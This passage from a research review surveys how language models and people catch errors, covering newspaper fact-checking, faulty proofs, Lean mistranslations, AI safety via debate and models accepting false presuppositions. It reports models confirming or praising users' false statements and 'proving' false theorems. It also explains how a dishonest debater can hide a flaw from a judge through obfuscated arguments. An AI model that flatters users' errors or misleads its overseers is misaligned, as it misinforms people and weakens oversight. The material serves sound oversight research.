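Subtracting one from the other gives $k \approx 44\%$, so $g \approx 86\%$. On this reading, GPT-5.2 could judge fewer than half of the claims and answered "false" to most of the others. Real judgments are matters of degree, so the calculation is rough, but it shows that a model can reach a hit rate of 92% with little knowledge.

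The habit also changed with how the question was asked. When GPT-5.2 received the claims in lists of ten, the share of false claims it rejected fell by 11 points to 80.9%, but it confirmed 68.5% of the true ones, and its overall accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.7%. By the same calculation, $k$ rises to 49% and $g$ falls to 62%. The lists may not be the reason, since only the list instructions asked the model to allow for differences between linguistic theories.

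When the model must choose between a true claim and its false counterpart, a habit of answering "false" doesn't help it. GPT-5.2 chose the true claim 80.9% of the time when that claim came first and 78.3% when it came second. These scores are not comparable with the others, because choosing the better of two claims is easier than judging one alone. But they support the researchers' view that caution explains the rejections better than ignorance does.

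Style doesn't seem to have distinguished the false claims from the true ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell them apart by their wording, using a sample of 88, and the best was right 51.2% of the time, about the same as chance.

Some of the 113 rejections may also have been defensible. The researchers counted a claim as true because it came from a peer-reviewed article, but linguists disagree about syntax, and a claim can be true in one theory and false in another. A cautious reader can also easily reject a claim about all the verbs of a language by imagining a single exception.

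GPT-5.2 gave reasons for the false claims it accepted. For the claim that some intransitive verbs in Samoan take an ergative subject, it cited optional ergative marking. For another, about when speakers leave out prepositions, it reasoned from general principles to an explanation that no source supported. It also accepted a vague claim on the grounds that it was hard to falsify. A checker that is good at finding reasons can find them for false claims too.

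### Errors in newspaper articles

In all the tests described so far, someone had already picked out the claim or answer to judge. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sets the harder task of finding the error in a passage. The study was done at Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper publisher, and began with 234 corrections that Nikkei's newspaper printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 concerned a wrong word, such as "Washington State" for "Oregon State", and 79 a wrong number, date or unit, such as "per barrel" for "per gallon". Most of the others needed a whole phrase rewritten.

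People and language models make different mistakes. Journalists sometimes wrote names with the wrong Japanese characters that sound the same, added or dropped zeros, or used the wrong unit. The researchers found only one such mistake among more than 600 false answers in two benchmarks of language-model errors. A checker that does well on language-model errors may therefore have had little exposure to some common human errors.

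The researchers then planted similar errors in other Nikkei articles, replacing every occurrence of the chosen word so that the passage wouldn't contradict itself. The test had 1,200 passages, 100 of them unaltered. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had to mark the wrong words without looking anything up. It found 38.8% of them, and 78.7% of the words it marked were actual errors (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 52.0%; F1 is low if either figure is low. Precision would be much lower in an ordinary newspaper, where errors are rare, because 11 of every 12 test passages contained one.

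The researchers sorted the planted errors into three levels of difficulty:

- **Level 1:** a reader can find the error from the surrounding text alone. One passage said that a company's 306 shops had "decreased" to 693.
- **Level 2:** a reader also needs knowledge of the world. One passage described a banker at Deutsche Bank as the long-time private banker of President Obama, when she was President Trump's.
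- **Level 3:** the error is hard to find even with knowledge of the world. One passage gave a price difference for a vaccine as 31% instead of 24%.

GPT-5.4 and a smaller model that the researchers trained for the task each scored highest on level 1 and much lower on level 2, which contains most of the errors.

On level 1, the checker needs only the passage. It has to compare two numbers with a verb, and the contradiction shows where the error is. On level 2, nothing in the passage suggests that "Obama" is wrong. The checker must already have learned who the banker's client was, and it must pick out that name to test and give its own information more weight than the text. Level 3 poses the same problem as Brandner's birthday, since a difference of 31% is about as plausible as one of 24%.

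Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that the model scores low on level 2 because its knowledge is limited or because it doesn't fully use what it knows. Their test can't show which explanation is right. To find out, they would also have to ask the model for each fact directly, as psychologists do with people who overlook the error when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark.

Scores also varied with the kind of error. The table shows GPT-5.4's F1 scores on a second test, which the researchers made from articles on the free news site Wikinews. The examples come from the Nikkei articles.

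| Kind of error | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | SoftBank bought Arm for 300 million yen (3 trillion) | 70.2% |
| Unit or period | Subic Bay is 200 miles from Scarborough Shoal (kilometres) | 57.1% |
| Name | The 1994 World Cup in Brazil (the United States) | 43.7% |
| Opposite word | House prices rose by 3.5% (fell) | 41.2% |
| Other number | A strike stopped 29 plants (31) | 37.3% |
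| Date | Apple unveiled the iPhone in January 2004 (2007) | 34.0% |

Errors in the number of digits or the unit are often conspicuous, even though detecting them officially requires knowledge of the world. Iwamoto and colleagues give the example of a giraffe 5.7 km tall. A reader can reject that without knowing the height of the tallest giraffe, whereas rejecting a count of 29 plants requires knowing that there were 31. But Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa, in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks*, found that detecting numerical errors often takes a good deal of common sense and is difficult even for recent language models.

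Training on labelled errors helped where there was a pattern to learn. Training on about 47,000 altered passages and 22,000 unaltered ones raised the smaller model's F1 score on the Nikkei passages from 10.9% to 36.2%. On Wikinews, the trained model scored higher than GPT-5.4 at spotting names written with the wrong characters, by 49.0% to 40.8%. But it scored only 16.0% on dates, where training on errors helps only if wrong dates look different from right ones.

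GPT-5.4 did far worse on the newspaper's real errors. The researchers turned 147 of the corrections into test cases, on which its F1 score was 16.9%, compared with 52.0% on the planted errors. They attribute the gap to background knowledge that the articles leave unstated and to mistakes more complex than a swapped word. Selection probably contributes too, because Nikkei checks its articles carefully before publication, so the printed errors are the ones its checkers missed. Many also concern facts that few people outside the story could know, such as whether a company had capital of 30 or 35 million yen.

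Errors of that sort don't test reasoning well, because reasoning alone can't reveal them, but they are a fair test of how much a newspaper could rely on a checker that can't look things up. An earlier, smaller study by the same team, *人間が書いた文章を対象としたHallucination検出ベンチマークの構築と評価* (2025), gives an example of the mistakes an editor might have to deal with. The researchers changed a passage about Japan's sesame imports to say that only 9,000 tonnes went to make oil, instead of 90,000. GPT-4o missed the changed figure but flagged the statement that more than 90% came from Africa, which the researchers had not changed.

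*MisSpans* (2026) tested 15 language models on finding the exact words that make a text false. All 15 had trouble locating the false words, but models that reason step by step before answering generally beat others of similar size on the more complex tasks.

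## Tests on flawed reasoning: reading the steps, formal proof and debate

An argument can fail even when a fact-checker finds nothing wrong with any of its sentences, because the fault may lie in how one sentence follows from another. Here is a short proof about any four numbers:

1. $a > b$. (Given)
2. $c > d$. (Given)
3. Therefore $a - c > b - d$. (Subtracting line 2 from line 1)

Line 3 doesn't follow. If $a$ is 5, $b$ is 4, $c$ is 3 and $d$ is 1, both given lines are true, but $a - c$ is 2 and $b - d$ is 3. *InT* (2026), a paper on training language models to repair their own reasoning, gives this inference as an example of a logical fallacy.

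The step is easy to accept because it looks like a valid one, adding two inequalities. Adding them does give $a + c > b + d$, and subtracting resembles adding much as Moses resembles Noah. Trying an example may not reveal the fault. With $a = 10$, $b = 4$, $c = 3$ and $d = 1$, line 3 happens to be true, since 7 is more than 3. The same fault is much easier to notice in everyday words. A shop that took in more money this year than last, and also spent more, has not necessarily made a bigger profit.

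Comparing the final answer with a known one catches many bad arguments, but misses those that reach the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which a language model wrote down the wrong equation, solved it to get −827, and in the next step gave the correct answer, 73. Dividing by a variable that might be zero is a subtler error. Going from $x^2 = 3x$ to $x = 3$ loses the solution $x = 0$. If $x$ is the number of passengers on a ferry that did not sail empty, the answer is still right, but the reasoning has a gap.

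A wrong answer shows that the reasoning contains a fault, but not where it is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) therefore tests detecting a fault separately from locating it. In one version of its physics test, a checker receives the correct final answer and must still find the first wrong step. In another, the checker judges one step at a time, with the later steps hidden.

The reasoning that follows a faulty step can be valid. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether two probability measures in quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. The measures are not equivalent, but the model answered incorrectly because it assumed that one of them was equivalent to a simpler measure. It called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", though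 it is false in three dimensions. The model's deductions from that assumption were correct, so a reader who checks only the deductions will find no mistake.

### Contradictions, inventions and omissions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted faults in chains of thought and measured how often people and models noticed them. Chains of thought are the step-by-step explanations that language models write on the way to an answer. Each chain discussed a picture and a short description of a social situation, then judged an action morally acceptable or unacceptable.

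The researchers took 400 situations and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, write a sound chain for each. Half of the final set of 800 items had the verdict that the source collection gives as correct, and half had the opposite one. Some chains stayed as they were. In the others, a program picked a sentence that mattered to the verdict and made one of three changes:

- **Omission:** it deleted the sentence and smoothed over the join.
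- **Contradiction:** it rewrote the sentence to deny its main claim, so that it clashed with an earlier one.
- **Invention** (the paper's term is "hallucination"): it added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Another model then checked that each altered chain had only the intended fault. Two people reviewed a sample of 120 chains and confirmed the intended fault in 95.8%.

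Each of 800 American crowd workers judged one item. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system. Six vision-language models (models that take pictures as well as text), including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the same chains for errors. The table shows how often each group reported an error.

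| Planted fault | People | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains. They reported one only 24 percentage points more often when a chain had an omission, but more than 50 points more often when it had a contradiction.

The models still missed most omissions when the researchers ran the check five times on each chain in a smaller set. They found contradictions every time but omissions in only 28.4% of the attempts, and they missed 58% of the omissions in all five.

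Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because the reader has to reconstruct the argument and realise that it needs a premise nobody has stated. With a contradiction, the reader can see both of the clashing sentences, and an invented detail can be checked against the picture. Park and colleagues add that readers may think a missing step is too obvious to mention, like the premise that bachelors are unmarried. Some of the omissions that people seemed to miss may therefore have been gaps that they filled in correctly.

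The wording of the question had a large effect on the models. In a further test, the researchers tried three sets of instructions:

| Instruction | False alarms | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Inventions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is an error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Look for these three kinds of fault, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

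Adding definitions of the faults raised the hit rate for omissions by 48 points and left the false-alarm rate unchanged. The model could evidently recognise most of the gaps but didn't check for them when the question was general. Pressing it further mostly made it more likely to flag faults of any kind, including in half of the sound chains. Writing the definitions also requires knowing in advance which kinds of fault to expect.

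Agreement with the verdict made people less likely to report an error. When the verdict was the one the source collection gives as correct, they reported errors in 4% of sound chains and 31% of chains with an omission, a gap of 27 points. When it was the opposite, they reported errors in 27% and 48%, a gap of 21 points. Disagreeing with the verdict therefore made people more likely to object but no better at telling sound chains from faulty ones. This resembles belief bias in judging syllogisms.

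A confident tone seems to have a similar effect. People reported errors in 50.4% of chains with words like "might" and "perhaps", but in 40.5% of those with words like "definitely". Park and colleagues conclude that confidence makes people scrutinize the reasoning less. But these percentages seem to include both sound and faulty chains, since the average for faulty chains alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

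People who missed a fault trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound chain. Their average trust was 3.12, compared with 3.23 for people who read sound chains and 1.99 for those who noticed the fault.

The researchers also asked the six models to explain their own moral judgments step by step, without planting any faults in the answers. The paper reports that omissions were the most common fault, occurring in roughly 56–68% of these chains. That figure is doubtful because a later check in the same paper found faults of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains. The higher figure may be the share of faults that were omissions. The 23% is also odd, because the check used 50 chains and 23% of 50 is 11.5.

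### Finding the first wrong step

Mathematics allows cleaner tests than moral judgment does, because experts usually agree about which step is wrong. An early one was BIG-Bench Mistake, which Gladys Tyen and colleagues introduced in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2023). It has 2,186 chains of thought by Google's PaLM 2 on simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects that change hands. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the checker's task as giving the number of the incorrect step, or −1 if all are correct, without solving the problem. GPT-4, the best model at the time, was right on about 53% of the chains.

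ProcessBench (2024) uses 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, ranging from primary-school sums to Olympiad questions, and asks for the earliest error. Scores on it soon became high. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 87.9, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained specifically to score reasoning steps, reached 78.3. The score is the harmonic mean of the hit rate $h$ and the share of sound items that the checker passes, $1 - f$:

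$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2h(1-f)}{h + (1-f)}.$$

Neither passing everything nor rejecting everything gives a good score. This score doesn't depend on how common faults are, unlike the F1 score in the newspaper test.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made the task much harder. It used 80 recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so that a checker could not work backwards from an answer it had seen before. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and all the errors were the models' own. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and found 780 faulty steps.

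On this test, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 did best of the 29 checkers. It scored 69.7 when asked directly for the first wrong step, and 75.7 when it had to mark every step and the first one it rejected counted as its answer.

GPT-5 scored 85.8 on marking individual steps, but this partly reflects the marking rules. Pandit and colleagues count every step that relies on an earlier mistake as faulty, so a checker that finds the first fault can identify many later ones with little extra work. Other tests use different rules. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, a later step is wrong if it uses an earlier error to take the argument further, but not if it only repeats the error.

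Weak checkers failed by approving nearly everything. Judging by its published scores, Llama-3.3-70B passed about 98% of the sound steps and caught only about 10% of the faulty ones. Even ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong checker, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at one point and then treated them as equal everywhere. (For example, $x^2$ equals $2x$ at $x = 2$ but not at $x = 3$.) Seed-OSS also accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

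Longer reasoning raised the score of the model gpt-oss-120B on marking steps from 61.5 to 74.6. When the smaller gpt-oss-20B reasoned only briefly, taking a majority vote over up to 16 attempts barely improved its checking. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker needs time to work through each step in turn, which repeated short attempts don't provide.

They also conclude that checking is easier than solving, because the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than the models wrote correctly. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a checker that approved every step without reading any would be right about exactly the sound steps, so its score at checking would equal the model's score at solving.

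A checker can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores models' judgments of advanced proofs twice, first on the verdict alone and then also on the explanation and the location of the error. GPT-5.2 rejected 65.0% of the invalid proofs, but only 50.8% with an acceptable explanation, so more than a fifth of its correct rejections lacked one. Claude Opus 4.8 was more lenient, accepting 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejecting only 37.9% of the invalid ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best on the stricter measure, with a balanced F1 of 65.1.

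Models seem to do better at grading competition proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. MathArena used three models to grade answers to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had people review every solution. GPT-5.4's grades for the three graded models listed were within one percentage point of the final grades. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, compared with a final grade of 47.0%. The competition has only six problems, and the automatic grading may have influenced the reviewers.

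### Proving theorems that are false

The instructions in the single-step tests warn the checker that there may be an error. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) gave no such warning when it asked ten models to prove subtly false theorems.

The theorems came from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5-mini altered each one to make it false but still plausible, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reworded the altered versions and removed those that were meaningless or too easy. For example, a problem to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root became a problem to prove that it has none. The final set has 504 problems.

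GPT-5 did best, but it still produced a "proof" of the false statement 29.0% of the time, compared with 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A panel of language-model calls classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

Models often failed to object to the false version of a problem even when they could solve the original. On problems that ask for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false versions whose originals it had failed to solve, and 21.5% of those whose originals it had solved. Someone who can prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root knows enough to reject the claim that it has none, so this is the nearest mathematical equivalent of answering "two" to the question about Moses. However, a small language model, rather than a person, decided which originals counted as solved.

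Telling the models to check the statement first helped, most of all with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell by 34 points. But the improvement came mainly from answers that proved the correct theorem without pointing out that the user's version was false. Asking models how confident they were and using that to choose among 16 answers made little difference.

BrokenArXiv, one of MathArena's tests, does the same with research mathematics. Its 87 false statements were made by altering claims in the abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026. A model passes if it labels the statement false or reports that it can't prove it. The table compares the models' pass rates with their scores on research questions that have a definite answer.

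| Model | Research questions answered correctly | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered questions about equally well, but GPT-5.4 passed more than twice as often on false statements. So models of similar ability can differ a good deal in how often they object. That rate can also change quickly between versions, as GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as its predecessor.

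The models tested in BrokenMath and Hard2Verify are at least a generation old, and developers have released stronger models than GPT-5.5, so the published percentages are poor estimates of how the best current models perform. However, the 2026 results suggest that the weakness has persisted through several gains in mathematical ability, because models that answer most research questions correctly still "proved" most of the false statements.

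BrokenArXiv contains no true statements, so it can't distinguish a careful model from one that rejects everything. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model on 3,026 pairs of mathematical statements, one true and one altered, rewarding it for labelling each one correctly. Training raised its score from 40.4% to 86.9% when it was asked to judge BrokenArXiv's statements. But on a set of 200 true and 200 false statements, the trained model rejected 51.5% of the true ones as well as 79% of the false ones.

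Training helped, since the checker had previously rejected true and false statements equally often. But if 5% of the statements in a paper were false and its rejection rates stayed the same, only about 7.5% of its objections would be right. Cheng and colleagues say that a checker which rejects half of all valid mathematics is not yet useful as a filter. Its judgment was better when it could compare statements. It gave different verdicts on the two statements in a pair 41% of the time, and in 84% of those cases picked out the false one.

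### Formal proof and the risk of mistranslation

A proof assistant removes the need to judge steps by reading them. Most recent work uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the language, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The subtraction of inequalities would fail because no rule allows it.

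What the kernel can't check is whether the formal statement means what its author meant. *FaithformBench* (2026) collects cases in which a language model translated a deliberately false step into Lean and the result was a valid theorem. In one, the original problem has a real number $x$ with $3^x = 5$. It follows that

$$3^{x+2} = 9 \cdot 3^x = 45.$$

The researchers changed the 45 to 51, and the model translated the false step like this:

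`theorem (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51`

The symbol ℕ makes $x$ a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of a real one. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, never 5, so the assumption `h` can never hold. In standard logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption. Lean therefore accepts a proof that the answer is 51, and would also accept a proof that it is 52.

This fault leaves a trace, because the proof begins by deriving a contradiction from the assumptions. A program can test for that. Another example in *FaithformBench* has no impossible assumption:

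$$\frac{1}{n^2 + 5n + 4} = \frac{1}{(n+2)(n+3)}.$$

For ordinary fractions this is false, since $(n+2)(n+3)$ is $n^2 + 5n + 6$. With $n = 0$, the sides are 1/4 and 1/6. But Lean discards the remainder when it divides natural numbers, so 1/4 and 1/6 both become 0. Both sides are 0 for every $n$, so the theorem is true. In other cases the translator replaced the false claim with something trivial, such as 330 − 10 = 330 − 10. A user who sees only that Lean accepted the proof would think Lean had verified the false step.

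Mistranslations are common even in material that researchers rely on. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh examined miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems with Lean versions, and found that the formal statement differed from the ordinary one in more than half. Some of these differences made the problem easier, so not all of them turned a false claim into a true one.

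They also tested the whole process, in which a model reads the problem in ordinary language, translates it and proves it. Published scores were 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would give about 67% overall if the two were independent. The best result was about 36%, because a proof counted only if it proved the problem as originally stated. After they corrected the discrepancies, the best result rose to 70%.

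People can check translations by hand, as they do for ArXivLean, a MathArena test in which models must prove recent research results in Lean. This relies on a human reader again, but the reader has to check only the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The proofs are still hard to produce. GPT-5.5 proved 7 of the 41 results, and *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that one problem can require thousands of lines of code.

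Even a perfect translation preserves any errors in the text. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that language models tried to settle 200 conjectures picked at random from recent papers and proposed answers to 125. The researchers suspect that some of the proposed counterexamples refute a conjecture as written but not as intended. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each answer, so the solver and reviewer may also share mistakes, much as a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample.

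### Letting two debaters find the step

Most arguments, in mathematics and elsewhere, will never be formalized. Debate lets a judge assess a long argument without checking all of it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person who knows less than they do decides which has won. Each debater has a reason to find faults in the other's case, so the judge can concentrate on the point they dispute.

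Suppose two clerks add up the same 1,000 fares and get different totals. The judge asks both for their running total after 500 fares. If these subtotals differ, the judge searches the first half for the disagreement, and otherwise the second half. The judge keeps halving the remaining stretch in the same way. After about ten questions, the clerks agree on one subtotal and disagree on the next, and the judge settles the dispute with a single addition.

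In an ordinary argument, the honest debater can point straight to the weak step. The judge then only has to check whether that step is true, which is often much easier than finding it.

Debate relies on the honest debater knowing where the fault is. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments where that fails. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a wrong conclusion from many plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater can tell which.

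For example, dividing $2^{p-1}$ by any odd prime $p$ leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run the same test on a 600-digit number in moments, but for many numbers of that size nobody knows a practical way to find the factors.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims such a number is prime and divides the claim into a hundred parts, each stating that the number has no factors in a certain range. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but not which. If only one part is false and the judge picks a part at random, the chance of choosing the false one is 1%, and even then the range is far too large to search. In this example the honest debater could explain the remainder test instead, but Barnes and Christiano worry about questions where the honest side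 has no such argument that the judge can follow.

A judge who rejected every long argument in which each step has a small chance of being wrong would reject truths as well as falsehoods. A sound argument of a hundred steps may look the same as a flawed one, with each step seeming 99% certain and the honest debater unable to prove that all of them hold.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then dispute particular estimates, and the debate continues on a disputed claim. If the prover has hidden the error so well that even she doesn't know where it is, she can't reliably show which estimates are wrong.

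The estimator can give each step of a hundred-step argument a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is only about 37%, so the argument gives no good reason to accept the conclusion, even though nobody has found a bad step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under this protocol an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, provided that the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't much change the probability of the whole. The chain of a hundred steps isn't stable, since lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers that of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An honest prover therefore needs a more stable argument, perhaps one with several independent lines of support. The theorem doesn't show that every true claim has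 such an argument, and the protocol may fail to establish a claim whose only proof is long and unstable.

### How well judges do in practice

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them. A pixel can't be misleading in the way a sentence can, so this showed only that debate works in a very simple case.

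Results with language have been mixed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for two answers to a question about a passage. The arguments did not improve their accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues allowed longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where some people debated and others judged. The judges couldn't read the story but saw verified quotations from it. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

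Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with the debates and 60% without help, while model judges answered 76% and 48% correctly.

These gains are large, but the judges mainly lacked facts, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. A judge who accepts a faulty proof has every line and fails to notice that one doesn't follow. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues included tasks where the judge had all the information, such as mathematics and logic. Debate beat a single adviser on every task in the study. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge lacked the text, but results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the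 same information.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) tests a related method with newer models, in which one model defends an answer and another questions it without arguing for a rival answer. With GPT-5.5 as the defender and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the questioner, the method rated 52% of the answers to 513 very difficult questions as high-confidence. Only 59.0% of these were right, though that was better than 31.0% for the rest. The method separated right answers from wrong ones much better in mathematics, where 76.7% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 27.6% of the rest. In engineering, which had only 25 questions, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the others (31.2% compared with 55.6%).

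## False assumptions in conversation: knowing and objecting

Unlike in a debate, nobody in an ordinary conversation has the job of finding faults in what the other person says. Suppose a student asks for reading on why sunspots peak every hundred years. Whoever answers has to decide whether to add that the peaks come about every eleven years. Language models often leave out such corrections, even when they would reject the same statement if asked whether it was true.

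### Common ground and accommodation

In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Stalnaker described conversations in terms of a common ground, which is everything the participants take for granted for the purposes of the conversation and expect one another to take for granted. If someone says "The ferry is late" and nobody objects, its lateness becomes part of the common ground. Stalnaker modelled this using the set of possible worlds in which everything in the common ground is true. Each accepted statement removes the worlds in which it is false.

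People often rely on presuppositions that aren't yet in the common ground, although on this picture they should be. A passenger who tells a stranger "My sister runs the ticket office" presupposes that she has a sister, and the stranger starts taking that for granted. David Lewis called this accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). By his rule, a missing presupposition takes effect as soon as someone says something that requires it, within certain limits and as long as nobody objects. The stranger would probably question a less plausible presupposition, such as that the passenger has a pet giraffe.

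A person can accept a claim for the sake of conversation without believing it. A clerk who hears a tourist call the Danube the longest river in Europe can sell him a ticket without correcting him, so her silence is weak evidence of what she believes. A language model's helpful reply to a user who makes the same claim is equally weak evidence of what the model would answer if asked directly which river is longest.

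A listener who wants to object has to interrupt. The linguist Kai von Fintel recommended "Hey, wait a minute" as a test for presuppositions, because people use it to go back to something the speaker treated as settled. If someone begins a sentence with "Since Hungary adopted the euro", a natural reply is "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know Hungary had adopted the euro". The same reply would be odd if the speaker had just announced the adoption as news.

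### The same statement, asked about and assumed

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how often seven language models object to a false statement when the user asks about it and when the user assumes it. The statements came from MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI published in many languages. The researchers kept questions whose answers complete a sentence, so each question gave one true statement and three false ones. They tested 537 false statements in each of five languages: English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

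Each statement appeared in three types of prompt. In the verification prompt, the user asked whether the statement was true. In the novice prompt, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or resources related to the statement. In the expert prompt, a professor of the subject asked for academic papers on the statement. Some of the students and professors also said where the statement came from, such as a textbook, a friend, the Internet or the professor's own research.

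The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked the phrases in each reply that commented on the user's statement and sorted them into explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise and confirmation. Native speakers checked a sample of its annotations in every language, and agreement was generally lowest on indirect pushback.

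Pushback of either kind appeared in 65.3% of the replies to students and professors. The rest contained no objection to the false statement, and some praised or confirmed it. Most of the models pushed back noticeably less often than when the prompt asked them to verify the statement, with the smallest drop in the two Qwen models. All seven models objected less to a statement from a textbook than to the same statement from a friend.

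The 65.3% probably understates how often replies contained the right information. If a model answers the student with a list of articles on the eleven-year solar cycle, the reply contradicts her figure of a hundred years without commenting on it. The researchers couldn't label such cases reliably, so they counted only phrases that an ordinary reader would recognise as comment. A missing objection also doesn't always mean that a model left out something it could have said, because the models misjudged some statements even when asked about them directly. The drop from verification to the other prompts is better evidence that models left out objections they could have made.

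Even when the models objected, they were often unclear. Typically, fewer than half of the replies with pushback contained an explicit refutation, and in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba most contained only indirect pushback. Of all the replies to students and professors, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation (60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), and these usually began with the praise or confirmation.

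Models also accept false assumptions where these can do more damage, as in politics and medicine. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* tested GPT-4o and two small open models on political questions. All three had trouble recognising false presuppositions, and their success varied with the grammatical construction, the political party in the question and how probable the scenario was. In medicine, Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes models that complied with illogical requests even though they had the information to object. Such a request might ask a model to tell patients to replace Tylenol with acetaminophen, which is the drug in Tylenol.

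Most of these models are no longer the newest, and some newer ones do better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7% of false premises, Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% and Mythos Preview rejected 80.0%, on a test that Anthropic had made harder than its earlier versions. These rates can't be compared with the 65.3%, because the questions and scoring were different, but they suggest that stronger models still have the problem to a lesser degree.

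### More insistent users and longer reasoning

A model that reasons step by step before it answers has more opportunity to notice a false assumption. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether it does. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true, some false and a few mixed, and expressed each one at five strengths. For the claim about the Danube, the requests might run as follows:

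0. Is the Danube the longest river in Europe?
1. I think the Danube may be the longest river in Europe. Is it?
2. Which surveys established that the Danube is the longest river in Europe?
3. Write an article about how the Danube is the longest river in Europe.
4. Write a report, with citations, proving that the Danube is the longest river in Europe.

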